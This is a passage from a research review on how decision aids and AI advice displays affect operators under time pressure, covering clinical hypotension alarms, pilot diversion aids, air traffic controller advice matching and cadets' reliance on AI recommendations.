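The pop-up was right much more often than the pressure alarms, but it had the advantage of waiting 40 seconds. When the researchers made the alarms wait as long, the differences largely disappeared. Most of the apparent benefit came from ignoring brief dips, which any monitor could do. The table also shows why a score of 85 should not be read as an 85% chance, at least under this strict count.

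The recordings can't show whether anaesthetists would respond equally well to both alarms. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026) is the protocol for a Dutch trial that will compare them in live operations, where clinicians will be free to ignore either alarm.

#### Better readings, but no clear benefit to patients

The largest test so far is a randomised trial with 917 patients at 28 hospitals. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary care with a treatment plan that started when the index exceeded 80 and used the measurements to choose between fluids and drugs. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients treated with the index and 7.0% of those given ordinary care. The uncertainty around that difference ranged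 from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase. Overall complication rates were 31.9% with the index and 29.7% with ordinary care, and the median hospital stay was six days in both groups.

The researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely the anaesthetists followed the plan, so the trial can't show whether the index failed to prevent low pressure or prevented it without helping the kidneys. A smaller randomised trial of 150 lung-surgery patients, described in *Year in Review 2025*, points to the second explanation. Habicher and colleagues found fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure with the index, but no reduction in kidney injury (5 of 75 patients, compared with 3 of 71).

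Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials in abdominal surgery, also found less low blood pressure during surgery but no significant improvement in outcomes that matter to patients. They rated the risk of bias as high, partly because the anaesthetists knew which patients were being managed with the index.

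These trials tested the score, the measurements and the treatment plan as a package, so they can't isolate the value of showing the factors. Doing that would require a group that gets the plan without the index. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, a small pilot in Germany, included such a group and reported less low blood pressure when doctors used the plan and the index together.

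### Explanations by dashboard and by conversation

A language model can explain contributing factors in conversation instead of charts. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had some experience of AI or machine learning. Each reviewed 20 alerts from software that detects attacks on drone networks, six of which the software had got wrong, and gave a judgement before and after using the explanation. One group saw only the software's verdict, another had a dashboard of charts, and the third could question a chatbot that ran the same analyses as the dashboard and summarised the results.

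| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but mostly by bringing people up to the software's level of 70%, which they could have reached by accepting every verdict. In the process, people abandoned many of their own correct answers. They rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 compared with 3.90) but made no better decisions with it.

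Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent summary is easier to accept than a set of charts, while charts leave readers to examine the evidence themselves. Longer explanations had a similar effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is weaker evidence that conversation is worse than a dashboard, because the significance tests compared all three groups together. They also deliberately mixed correct and wrong verdicts at high and low confidence, so people could not use the software's confidence to spot its errors.

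The task was to review alerts after the event, so nobody had a deadline. An operator with ten seconds has no time to phrase a question, wait for the answer and read a paragraph. Nguyen and colleagues propose that when confidence is low, users should have to check a claim against a chart before they confirm a countermeasure. This could help an investigator, but in a cockpit the check would use up the time the advice was meant to save.

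### How many factors to show, and in what order

None of these experiments compared two factors with three or five, so no tested number exists. A designer can still estimate whether each one is worth the time it takes to read. Let q be the chance that a factor exposes a mistake in the advice that the operator would otherwise miss, H the harm avoided by catching it, t the seconds needed to read and judge the factor, and c the cost of each second's delay. The factor is worth showing when:

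qH > ct, or qH / t > c

The figures below are for an imaginary landing planner, with H set at 100 points.

| Factor | Chance of exposing a mistake | Time to read | Benefit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind used in the calculation | 8% | 2 s | 4 points |
| Age of the runway data | 3% | 1 s | 3 points |
| Runway length | 0.5% | 1 s | 0.5 points |
| Chart of feature attributions | 1% | 5 s | 0.2 points |

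If the crew loses 1 point for each second of delay, the display should show the wind and then the age of the data. At 3.5 points a second it should show only the wind, and at 5 points only the advice. The calculation assumes that each factor exposes different mistakes and that the crew would recognise them. The Australian students often missed mistakes even when the error was on the screen, so a designer should measure q with real operators rather than guess it.

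The most useful factors to show are often those the operator doesn't already know. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied how 25 physicians used eight kinds of AI information when treating simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It concluded that such information should add to what experts know about complex cases. For example, runway length may weigh heavily in a planner's calculation, but showing it may not help a captain who has landed on that runway for years.

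*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* sets out the usual three levels of transparency: what the software proposes, why, and what will happen if the operator follows the advice. A display need not present them in that order. Sadler and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposal and the expected result, because reading the reasons could cause an unacceptable delay. For a gliding airliner, the first line could read "Runway 13, 60% chance", followed by the wind that the planner assumed.

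When the factors determine the action, the screen should list them in the order the operator makes the decisions. In Habicher's trial, the anaesthetist first checked whether the patient was likely to respond to fluid. If not, the anaesthetist checked whether the heart was pumping too little blood and, if so, gave a drug to strengthen it. If the heart was pumping enough but blood pressure was still low, the anaesthetist gave a drug to tighten the blood vessels. Listing the measurements in that order lets the reader stop at the first one that settles the treatment. Sorting them by influence on the score could put that measurement last.

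A display should also name important facts that the software left out. In the NASA scenario with the sick passenger, a line such as "Medical care not considered" would have alerted the pilot to the one fact that should have changed the ranking. A pilot can read that line in about a second, and unlike another argument for the recommended runway, it gives the pilot a reason not to follow the advice. The attribution chart can be shown later, in the debriefing.

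## When the advice appears and how long it takes to use

Reading the display is only one of the things an operator has to do before time runs out. A designer can add them up in a time budget:

Margin = time to the point of no return − (time to detect + read + judge + act)

The point of no return is the moment after which the action no longer works. Judging means deciding whether to follow the advice, and acting means starting the response. A negative margin means the advice comes too late.

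Suppose a gliding airliner will lose its last reachable runway in 30 seconds. If the crew needs 8 seconds to recognise the failure and 7 to begin the turn, it has 15 seconds to read and judge the advice. Suppose instead that an airliner over the sea has a sick passenger, and that after 10 minutes turning back to the nearest airport will no longer save time. If the crew needs one minute to understand the problem and two to arrange the turn, it has seven minutes to read and judge the advice.

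| What the display shows | Time to read and judge | Margin in the 30-second case | Margin in the 10-minute case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command and the word "high" | 5 s | 10 s | 6 min 55 s |
| Three options with category words | 10.0 s | 5 s | 6 min 50 s |
| Three options with percentages | 14.7 s | 0.3 s | 6 min 45 s |
| Three options with percentages and reasons | 60 s | −45 s | 6 min |
| Full comparison of weather, runways and hospitals | 240 s | −225 s | 3 min |

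The 10.0 and 14.7 seconds are average decision times from the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, and the other times are invented. A crew that also had to fly an aircraft would probably be slower. Planning around an average is also risky, because if the average operator has only 0.3 seconds to spare, many others will be late. The 30-second case therefore leaves time for a command, a one-word confidence level and perhaps a countdown, while the 10-minute case leaves time for probabilities, reasons and a list of what the software left out.

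Good displays already save pilots some reading. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann quote a pilot who only checks that the hydraulic pressure is in the green range, without reading whether it is 260 or 280 bar.

The time budget also determines when to withdraw advice. If a pilot needs 5 seconds to read and judge a command and 7 to act on it, the display should stop recommending a runway that will be out of reach in less than 12 seconds. Under this rule, the display would not have shown the first recommendation for Flight 1549, which was out of date within 4 seconds.

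When the advice appears also affects how long it takes to use. If operators have to request it, asking takes extra time. If it appears after they have made their own decision, they have to judge a second time. Hints shown throughout the flight let operators do some of the reading and judging before the emergency starts.

### Advice the operator has to ask for

Showing advice only on request keeps the screen clear, but requesting it takes effort when operators have little time to spare. Endsley and Kiris describe a 1986 experiment by Aretz, Guardino, Porterfield and McClain with an expert system in a simulated flight task. Requesting the advice took enough effort to lower overall mission performance. Performance was significantly better when the advice appeared automatically than when it appeared on request, and it was also better than with no advice.

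The four pilots whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed were similarly worried about "clumsy automation", which reduces workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is high. For example, a pilot might have to dismiss suggestions that no longer fit the situation, or type in information that the software needs.

Operators may also ask for advice more often when they have the least time to use it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had planners match missiles to missions under time pressure that increased towards the end of the task. Under time pressure, planners called on the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change their problem-solving strategies.

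When operators have 30 seconds to handle a problem, the recommendation should appear automatically. Having them tap to request information makes more sense for the details behind the recommendation, and for problems where a few extra seconds hardly matter.

### Hints that start before the emergency

In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022), Storath, Zhang and colleagues showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups of an aid for diversions, which are landings at an airport other than the planned one. In one mock-up, the pilot entered criteria, such as the minimum runway length, and the aid then ranked the airports. The other only flagged possible problems at each airport, such as heavy rain, and pilots could use it throughout the flight.

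The pilots refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust the aid. One said that using it while worrying about its mistakes would occupy a pilot "more than taking the decision myself". They wanted a system they could simply rely on, although two stressed that pilots never trust anything blindly.

An aid will sometimes be wrong, but pilots can do much of the checking before a diversion. One of the three pilots interviewed had experienced only four or five diversions in twelve years, and doubted that pilots would accept a tool they used only on those occasions. If they also used it on ordinary flights, they could learn where it was weak while they had time to compare it with other sources. The pilots seemed to prefer the continuous hints, but three interviews are weak evidence, and Storath and colleagues call the study work in progress.

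#### Four versions of a diversion aid

Some of the same researchers then tested the idea in *Beyond Recommendations* with 32 professional pilots, who had flown a median of 2,500 hours. They assigned eight pilots to each version of the aid. Each pilot flew an Airbus A320 in a desktop simulator, with the aid on a tablet beside it.

| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Nothing | Airports with their runways, weather, flight time and remaining fuel |
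| Recommendations | Nothing | The same table with problems highlighted and up to three airports recommended |
| Continuous hints | The table with problems highlighted | The same table with highlights to suit the emergency |
| Both | The table with problems highlighted | Highlights and recommendations |

The pilots faced three problems, always in the same order. First, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the aid sensibly recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. Next, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommended Casablanca, the nearest option. Finally, Hamburg airport closed an hour before landing, and the aid recommended Hanover. This last recommendation was a trap because the aid did not consider traffic, and other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up. The researchers counted a pilot as overreliant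 if the pilot chose Hanover without considering the diverted traffic.

| Version | Time saved over the plain table after the engine failure | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | – | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 s | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 99 s | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 119 s | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations alone saved the least time and misled the most pilots. Because the groups were small, only some of these differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. The time savings are significant for continuous hints, with or without recommendations, but not for recommendations alone. Overreliance differed significantly from that with the plain table only when pilots saw recommendations alone.

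In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pilots with the plain table decided about as fast as those with either kind of help alone, because hurried pilots checked little more than the nearest airports. When Hamburg closed, pilots were not in a hurry, and decision times did not differ significantly.

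The researchers attribute much of this to the direction in which pilots reasoned. A pilot reasoning forward starts from the situation and works towards a choice, while one reasoning backward starts from the recommendation and looks for something wrong with it. Pilots with continuous hints had often picked Casablanca before anyone fell ill, in case they needed to land quickly, so the recommendation confirmed a plan they already had. Pilots who saw only the recommendation had to begin their checks when it appeared.

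The Hanover results also fit this explanation. Of the pilots given only recommendations, just two avoided Hanover, and both had ignored the recommendations while they thought the problem through. They could consider traffic because they did not start from a list that left it out.

Preparation was less useful when the emergency interrupted it or took an unexpected form. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

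The hints also introduced a bias. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but its runway was slightly wet and the aid marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table barely mentioned the runway, while many who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they judged the runway safe. A display without recommendations can still influence the choice through its colours, so designers need to set the threshold for a highlight as carefully as the threshold for an alert.

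The experiment's conditions probably favored continuous hints. Each scenario began only a couple of minutes before the problem, and the pilots knew something was about to happen. After months of uneventful flights, they might stop looking at the table. Each pilot also flew alone, while an airliner has a second pilot who might have thought of the traffic.

Ambulance crews prepare in a similar way. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States. One paramedic described using the drive to a call to look up the protocols it would probably require. An aid that offered these protocols during the drive would take up less of the crew's time with the patient.

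### Deciding first and seeing the advice second

Another way to protect an operator's own reasoning is to hide the advice until the operator has made a first choice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with members of the public, who used sets of rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. Its recommendation was the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

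In the main experiment, 316 people worked through puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no timer, while the others saw the time left in the session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red at zero, but they could still answer. Choosing the second-best medicine counts as half correct in the accuracy figures, and "bad advice" includes recommendations of that medicine.

| When the advice appeared | Timers | Accuracy | Time per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
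|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 66% | 86 s | – |
| Never | Yes | 51% | 44 s | – |
| Before the person's answer | No | 77% | 76 s | 41% |
| Before the person's answer | Yes | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 s | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 s | 44% |

Without timers, it made little difference when the advice appeared. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than people who decided before seeing it. They also followed significantly more bad advice, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

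Hurried people scored only 51% without help, while the AI's recommendations scored 70%, so relying on the AI more was reasonable on average. The extra bad advice they followed lowered their scores roughly as much as the extra good advice raised them. Relying on it more would be much less reasonable if following bad advice could crash an aircraft.

Fourteen seconds is about 3% of the seven minutes available in the 10-minute diversion, but almost all of the 15 seconds available in the 30-second glide. Deciding before seeing the advice is therefore a quick precaution in the diversion but nearly impossible in the glide. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) also warns that seeing an AI's help late may be less beneficial when time is short.

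A designer could also vary the timing from case to case. Swaroop and colleagues divided people into those who followed more bad advice and those who followed less. Under time pressure, the group that followed more bad advice scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came second. The other group did not benefit from the delay. This analysis was exploratory, and a real aid would need a way to identify hard cases before delaying its advice.

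In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with timers stayed fast when the timers were off. Crews who practise only 30-second emergencies might similarly rush a problem that allows ten minutes.

### Whether haste raises or lowers reliance

According to *Offloading Score* (2026), there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools. The paper therefore tests a new measure of reliance by checking whether people given one hour for a coding task score higher than people given four. The evidence is more mixed for decisions made in seconds or minutes.

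Some of the best support comes from Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone at first, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images had a time limit. The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert moved towards the AI:

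Reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

If an expert first estimated 20%, the AI estimated 40% and the expert's final estimate was 35%, reliance would be 15 / (5 + 15) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert fully adopted its estimate.

Experts relied on the AI significantly more under the time limit. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger, a harm that counting the errors alone would have missed. The AI still improved accuracy overall, though practice may explain some of the gain because the experts always did the aided round second.

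Relying more on an aid can also improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes research by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people tended to follow its advice and did at least as well as the aid alone.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. Cutting the time for that last step usually reduced their reliance on the advice, but cutting the time before the first answer had no consistent effect.

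In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. Rosbach and colleagues cite this research as a case in which time pressure lowered reliance.

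Many of these results fit the simple explanation that time pressure favours whichever response is quickest. When the advice is on the screen from the start, accepting it is quicker than working out an answer, but once the operator has answered, keeping that answer is quicker than studying the advice. Swaroop's results partly fit this explanation, since time pressure clearly increased overreliance when the advice came first but only slightly when it came second.

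The X-ray experiments are harder to explain, because showing a reliable aid's advice first should have helped hurried people. Perhaps they still had to search the image, so the advice gave them more to take in during the 4.5 seconds. These studies also differed in task, aid reliability and time pressure, so nobody can yet predict whether showing advice first will help or hurt on a new display, and designers have to test it with the real deadline.

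### Forced pauses

Designers can deliberately slow the operator down by having the software delay its recommendation, require the operator's own answer first, or block the next step for a few seconds. *Beyond Recommendations* reviews earlier studies in which such measures made people think more about the advice, though they disliked the measures. Airlines also teach crews to pause without any software. The hyphen in FOR-DEC, the decision routine described earlier, stands for a moment of reflection before the crew commits to a choice.

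A pause, like a contributing factor on the display, is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a 15-second pause prevents three wrong decisions in every 100, and each would do 100 points of harm. The pause then prevents an average of 3 points of harm per decision, so it is worthwhile only if each second of delay does less than 3 / 15 = 0.2 points of harm. During a diversion, a second of delay might do 0.01 points of harm, so the pause would do 0.15. During a glide, a second might do 1 point of harm, so the pause would do 15 and also use up all the time the crew has for reading and judging.

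A blank waiting period wastes time even when the crew has plenty. The display could show the weather, runways and fuel during the pause, then add its recommendation at the end. Several pilots in the diversion experiment similarly suggested showing recommendations only after they had reached their own decision. One compared this to a captain asking for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, so that the first officer doesn't simply agree.

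When an emergency lasts only seconds, pilots have to do their thinking beforehand, in training or while the flight is still normal. An early alert, such as the traffic call that comes before a TCAS command, can give them a little time to think.

### Speech and touch when the eyes are busy

A pilot who is looking out of the window can still hear a voice or feel a vibration, so these alerts shorten the time to detect the problem. If a spoken warning cut detection in the glide from 8 seconds to 4, the crew would have 19 seconds instead of 15 to read and judge the advice.

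Speech is a slow way to deliver detail, however. At 150 words a minute, "Climb, climb" takes less than a second, but a 30-word explanation takes 12 seconds. A listener, unlike a reader, can't skip to the important word or look back at the message afterwards. Speech also competes with the radio and the other pilot.

Nineteen of the emergency clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues said that information became distorted on its way from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. Crews missed or misheard details because of poor sound, fast speech and the demands of driving. Sometimes the radio message and the written notes disagreed. In one example, the patient was unresponsive according to the radio message but having seizures according to the notes that came seconds later.

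Spoken advice works best as a short, standard phrase with the same words on the screen. The speech and text must also change together. If the voice says "runway 13" just as the screen switches to runway 22, the crew has to spend time finding out which is current.

Tactile cues leave the eyes and ears free. *Presenting in-flight icing information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2002) compared tactile and visual cues for warning pilots that ice was starting to build up and for telling them what kind of icing it was. Spreading information across the senses was meant to stop the icing cues from interfering with the pilot's other tasks.

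Touch seems better suited to the warning than to the diagnosis, because a single vibration can mean "look at the icing display" and needs little interpretation. To show the type of icing, a designer might use a vibration on one arm for the wing and on the other for the tail, but a pilot who mixed them up could choose the wrong recovery. An iced aircraft may also be shaking, which could hide a weak vibration or make a pattern harder to recognise. A safer design would use vibration to attract attention and a few words on the screen to identify the type of icing.

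## Differences between operators and between workloads

Reading times vary widely around the average. One pilot may read a display in five seconds and another in ten, and either may take longer during an engine fire than in cruise. The table lists four differences between people separately from workload, which varies within one person.

| What varies | What it affects | How quickly it changes |
|---|---|---|
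| Expertise | How well the operator can check advice against experience | Over years |
| Cognitive ability, such as working memory and numeracy | How many figures the operator can remember, compare and interpret | Slowly, if at all |
| Disposition to trust machines | How readily the operator accepts unchecked advice | Slowly |
| Preferred way of solving the problem | Whether the advice looks sensible at first glance | Over years, with some day-to-day variation |
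| Workload | How much of the display the operator has time to read | Within minutes |

Expertise can change which format works best. In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, category words saved students time but did not significantly help pilots, so a designer who tested only students would have overestimated how much the words help pilots.

Working memory limits how many percentages a reader can compare at once. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army Research Laboratory, cites a review of 29 articles that linked 13 personal traits to differences in how people use charts and other visual displays, including their speed and accuracy. That research covers visual displays in general, so a designer can't use it to determine how much numeracy a pilot needs to use a confidence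 figure in ten seconds.

Other traits affect how far people rely on AI. Marusich and colleagues list trust in automation, neuroticism and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). They also expect cautious people to underuse an accurate aid and risk-takers to trust a poor one too much. Overreliance may itself be a lasting trait. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who relied too much on the AI in one part tended to do so in the next.

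### What operators like and what helps them

Operators' preferences among displays are a weak guide to how well they will perform with them. Bailey (1993) reviewed studies in which people performed well with systems they disliked or badly with systems they liked. Two newer studies in the same paper found that designers' preferences did not match users' measured performance. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John offer a theory of why both users and designers favour realistic displays that work poorly.

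In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) had nine trainee air traffic controllers use two displays of an aircraft's safe headings. One showed the safe headings at the current speed, and the other showed them for every speed at once. Trainees preferred the fuller display and said it made the reasons for the advice easier to understand, but with it they were no more likely to accept the advice and responded no faster.

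| Study | What people preferred | What the measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| Trujillo (1994) | A dial with a five-second prediction | Slightly worse estimates than with the standard dial |
| Friesen and colleagues (2022) | One recommended route | The best route in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 14 of 16 when the display showed the safe limits |
| Bailey | Designers' own choices of interface | Users' performance did not match those choices |
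| Smallman and St. John | Realistic displays | Poor performance |
| Westin and colleagues | The fuller display of safe headings | No gain in acceptance or response time |

The table includes only cases where preference and performance didn't match, so it can't show how often that happens. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* reports that people's ratings of confidence in their accuracy predicted performance better when given during the task than afterwards. Designers can't use popularity as evidence that a display works, but they still need to know what operators dislike, because a pilot may ignore or switch off an unpopular display.

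### Probabilistic weather on the flight deck

*Exploring General Aviation Pilots' Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather* (Knecht, 2019), a study for the FAA, shows how much pilots can differ when using the same display. The participants were 18 light-aircraft pilots recruited from a flight school, with a median age of 22 and a median of 290 flight hours. On a laptop, an artificial storm moved towards each pilot's aircraft, and the pilot had to turn to stay at least 20 nautical miles from the heavy weather.

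All three displays looped through three past radar pictures, and one showed nothing else. Another added a forecast for the next 30 minutes from a single run of a weather model. The third instead added the probability of heavy weather at each point, meaning the share of many model runs that predicted it there. Every pilot used each display with a growing, a shrinking and a constant-size storm, and then rated the displays from 1 to 7.

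| Display | Liking | How safe it would keep the pilot | Time per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past radar only | 3.5 | 2.8 | 60.5 s |
| With a single forecast | 5.4 | 4.8 | 82.3 s |
| With probabilities | 6.3 | 5.7 | 82.1 s |

Pilots rated both forecast displays significantly higher than past radar, but their ratings of the two forecasts did not differ significantly. They also spent about 22 seconds longer on each scenario when they had a forecast. They spent some of that time waiting, because the screen showed 0.7 pictures a second and one loop took 10 seconds with a forecast and about 4 without.

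Pilots' ratings of past radar ranged from 2 to 7, as did their ratings of the mental effort the probability display required. On average, they would accept a 22% chance of meeting heavy weather, but individual answers varied widely. A display designed for the average pilot could therefore seem too cautious to some pilots and too risky to others.

The study can't show which display would keep pilots safest, because its sponsors told Knecht not to measure how close the aircraft came to the storm. There is also reason to doubt that pilots used the probabilities well, since one reported having to change course late when an area that first looked mild turned orange and then red.

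This can happen even when the forecast is perfectly calibrated. A forecast is less certain further ahead, so it spreads the same storm over a larger area and gives each point a lower probability. In Knecht's idealised storm, the forecast error shrinks from 1.2 to 0.9 units as the aircraft approaches. The peak probability is proportional to 1/error², so it rises by a factor of:

(1.2 / 0.9)² = 1.78

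A point that showed 20% from a distance would then show about 36%. A pilot willing to accept 22% would have flown towards it and then had to turn away. In their written answers, only a few pilots described the main differences between the two kinds of forecast, although the wording of the questions may have discouraged longer answers.

### Advice in the controller's own style

Air traffic controllers differ in how they solve the same problem. When two aircraft are on crossing paths, one controller may turn the first aircraft behind the second, while another may slow the first or turn the second. The European MUFASA project tested whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it had high strategic conformance, meaning that it closely matched their own way of solving the problem.

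*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the main experiment, in which sixteen experienced controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Weeks later they saw disguised versions of the same traffic, with advice they believed came from automation. Half of the advice was actually the controller's own earlier solutions, and half was a colleague's different but workable ones. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. The experiment also compared simple traffic with complex traffic, which had more aircraft.

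| Condition | Advice accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 s |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 s |
| Complex traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 s |
| Simple traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 s |

Matching the advice to each controller's own solutions raised acceptance by 18 percentage points and saved a second. Controllers still rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, perhaps because people don't solve the same conflict the same way every time.

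Westin and colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up by giving 14 controllers and trainees the same conflict four times. Everyone repeated some feature of their solution at least three times out of four, but the feature differed from person to person. Some always turned the same aircraft, while others always sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one. An aid that copies the wrong feature of a controller's solutions may still seem to have a different style from the controller's.

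The follow-up gave weaker support for matching. Trainees accepted 77.8% of the matched advice and 66.7% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, matched or not, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that operators have checked the advice or think it is right.

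#### Learning a style from data

Replaying old solutions works only in an experiment, because a real aid has to handle new traffic. The later MAHALO project used machine learning to generate the advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested this advice with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed results from 32 of them. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers then compared advice personalised to each controller, advice in the group's average style, and optimised advice that ignored the controllers' habits.

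The project did not collect enough data to train a reliable model of each controller, so the researchers based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's solutions. But most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much distance they left.

Personal advice had no consistent advantage. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice, while in one Swedish scenario they agreed least with it. The optimised advice aimed to keep aircraft 6.6 to 7.7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers who normally left a similar distance mostly responded to it more favourably. Preferred separation may therefore explain much of what looked like a broader working style.

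Overall, greater transparency did not make controllers more willing to accept the advice. In some conditions, controllers who preferred a different separation from the advice's target responded less favourably when the display explained that target. This may not be a failure, because the explanation helped them see that the advice didn't suit them.

#### Copying the operator's mistakes

All the advice in the MUFASA experiment would have resolved the conflict, so accepting more of it did no harm. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that matched advice can also reproduce human errors.

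Matching an aid's advice to a controller's own choices makes the advice easier to accept, partly by removing disagreements that could expose an error. Suppose a controller chooses a poor solution in 10 of every 100 conflicts. An independent aid with the same error rate would also be wrong in about 1 of those 10 cases. In the other 9, it would suggest something better and give the controller a reason to look again. An aid that copied the controller perfectly would recommend the same poor solution in all 10.

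Westin also warns that a matched system can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how reliable it is. Designers who use matching to introduce a new aid therefore need separate evidence that its advice is good.

### Military cadets and the public

Training may change how people use advice even if the display stays the same. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

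Each person had either 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft to judge whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings, wingtips and tail. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also told people either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested.

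The main comparison used AI advice on the five easier aircraft:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

These percentages are shares of all trials, including those where the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

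The rejection figures probably overstate how much good advice people turned down. The analysis seems to include cases where the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and to count keeping that answer as a rejection. Kahn and colleagues describe it as covering advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but its 516 trials are close to the total number of times cadets would have received AI advice. That total is about 524, given 236 cadets, five easier aircraft each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. The similar rates for cadets and the public are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally reluctant to follow good advice.

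Cadets also responded more than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public changed 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advisers. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in real work, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Operators who use such descriptions could be especially vulnerable to a maker that exaggerates its testing.

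Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing, so the public had more reason to defer to an adviser. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. A trial that randomly assigned cadets to different training would be a better test.

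### The same operator under a higher workload

In the MUFASA experiment, the same 16 controllers worked in quiet and complex traffic, and complex traffic raised their acceptance of advice by almost as much as matching did. Measuring their reliance on advice only in quiet traffic would have underestimated their reliance in complex traffic by 18 points.

Westin suggests that busy controllers may not have fully evaluated the advice. Several said they felt "driven" by the display and cut short their own assessment when workload was high. Consistent with this, the gap between the controllers' agreement ratings for matched and unmatched advice was about half as large in complex traffic as in simple traffic, although this difference was not quite statistically significant.

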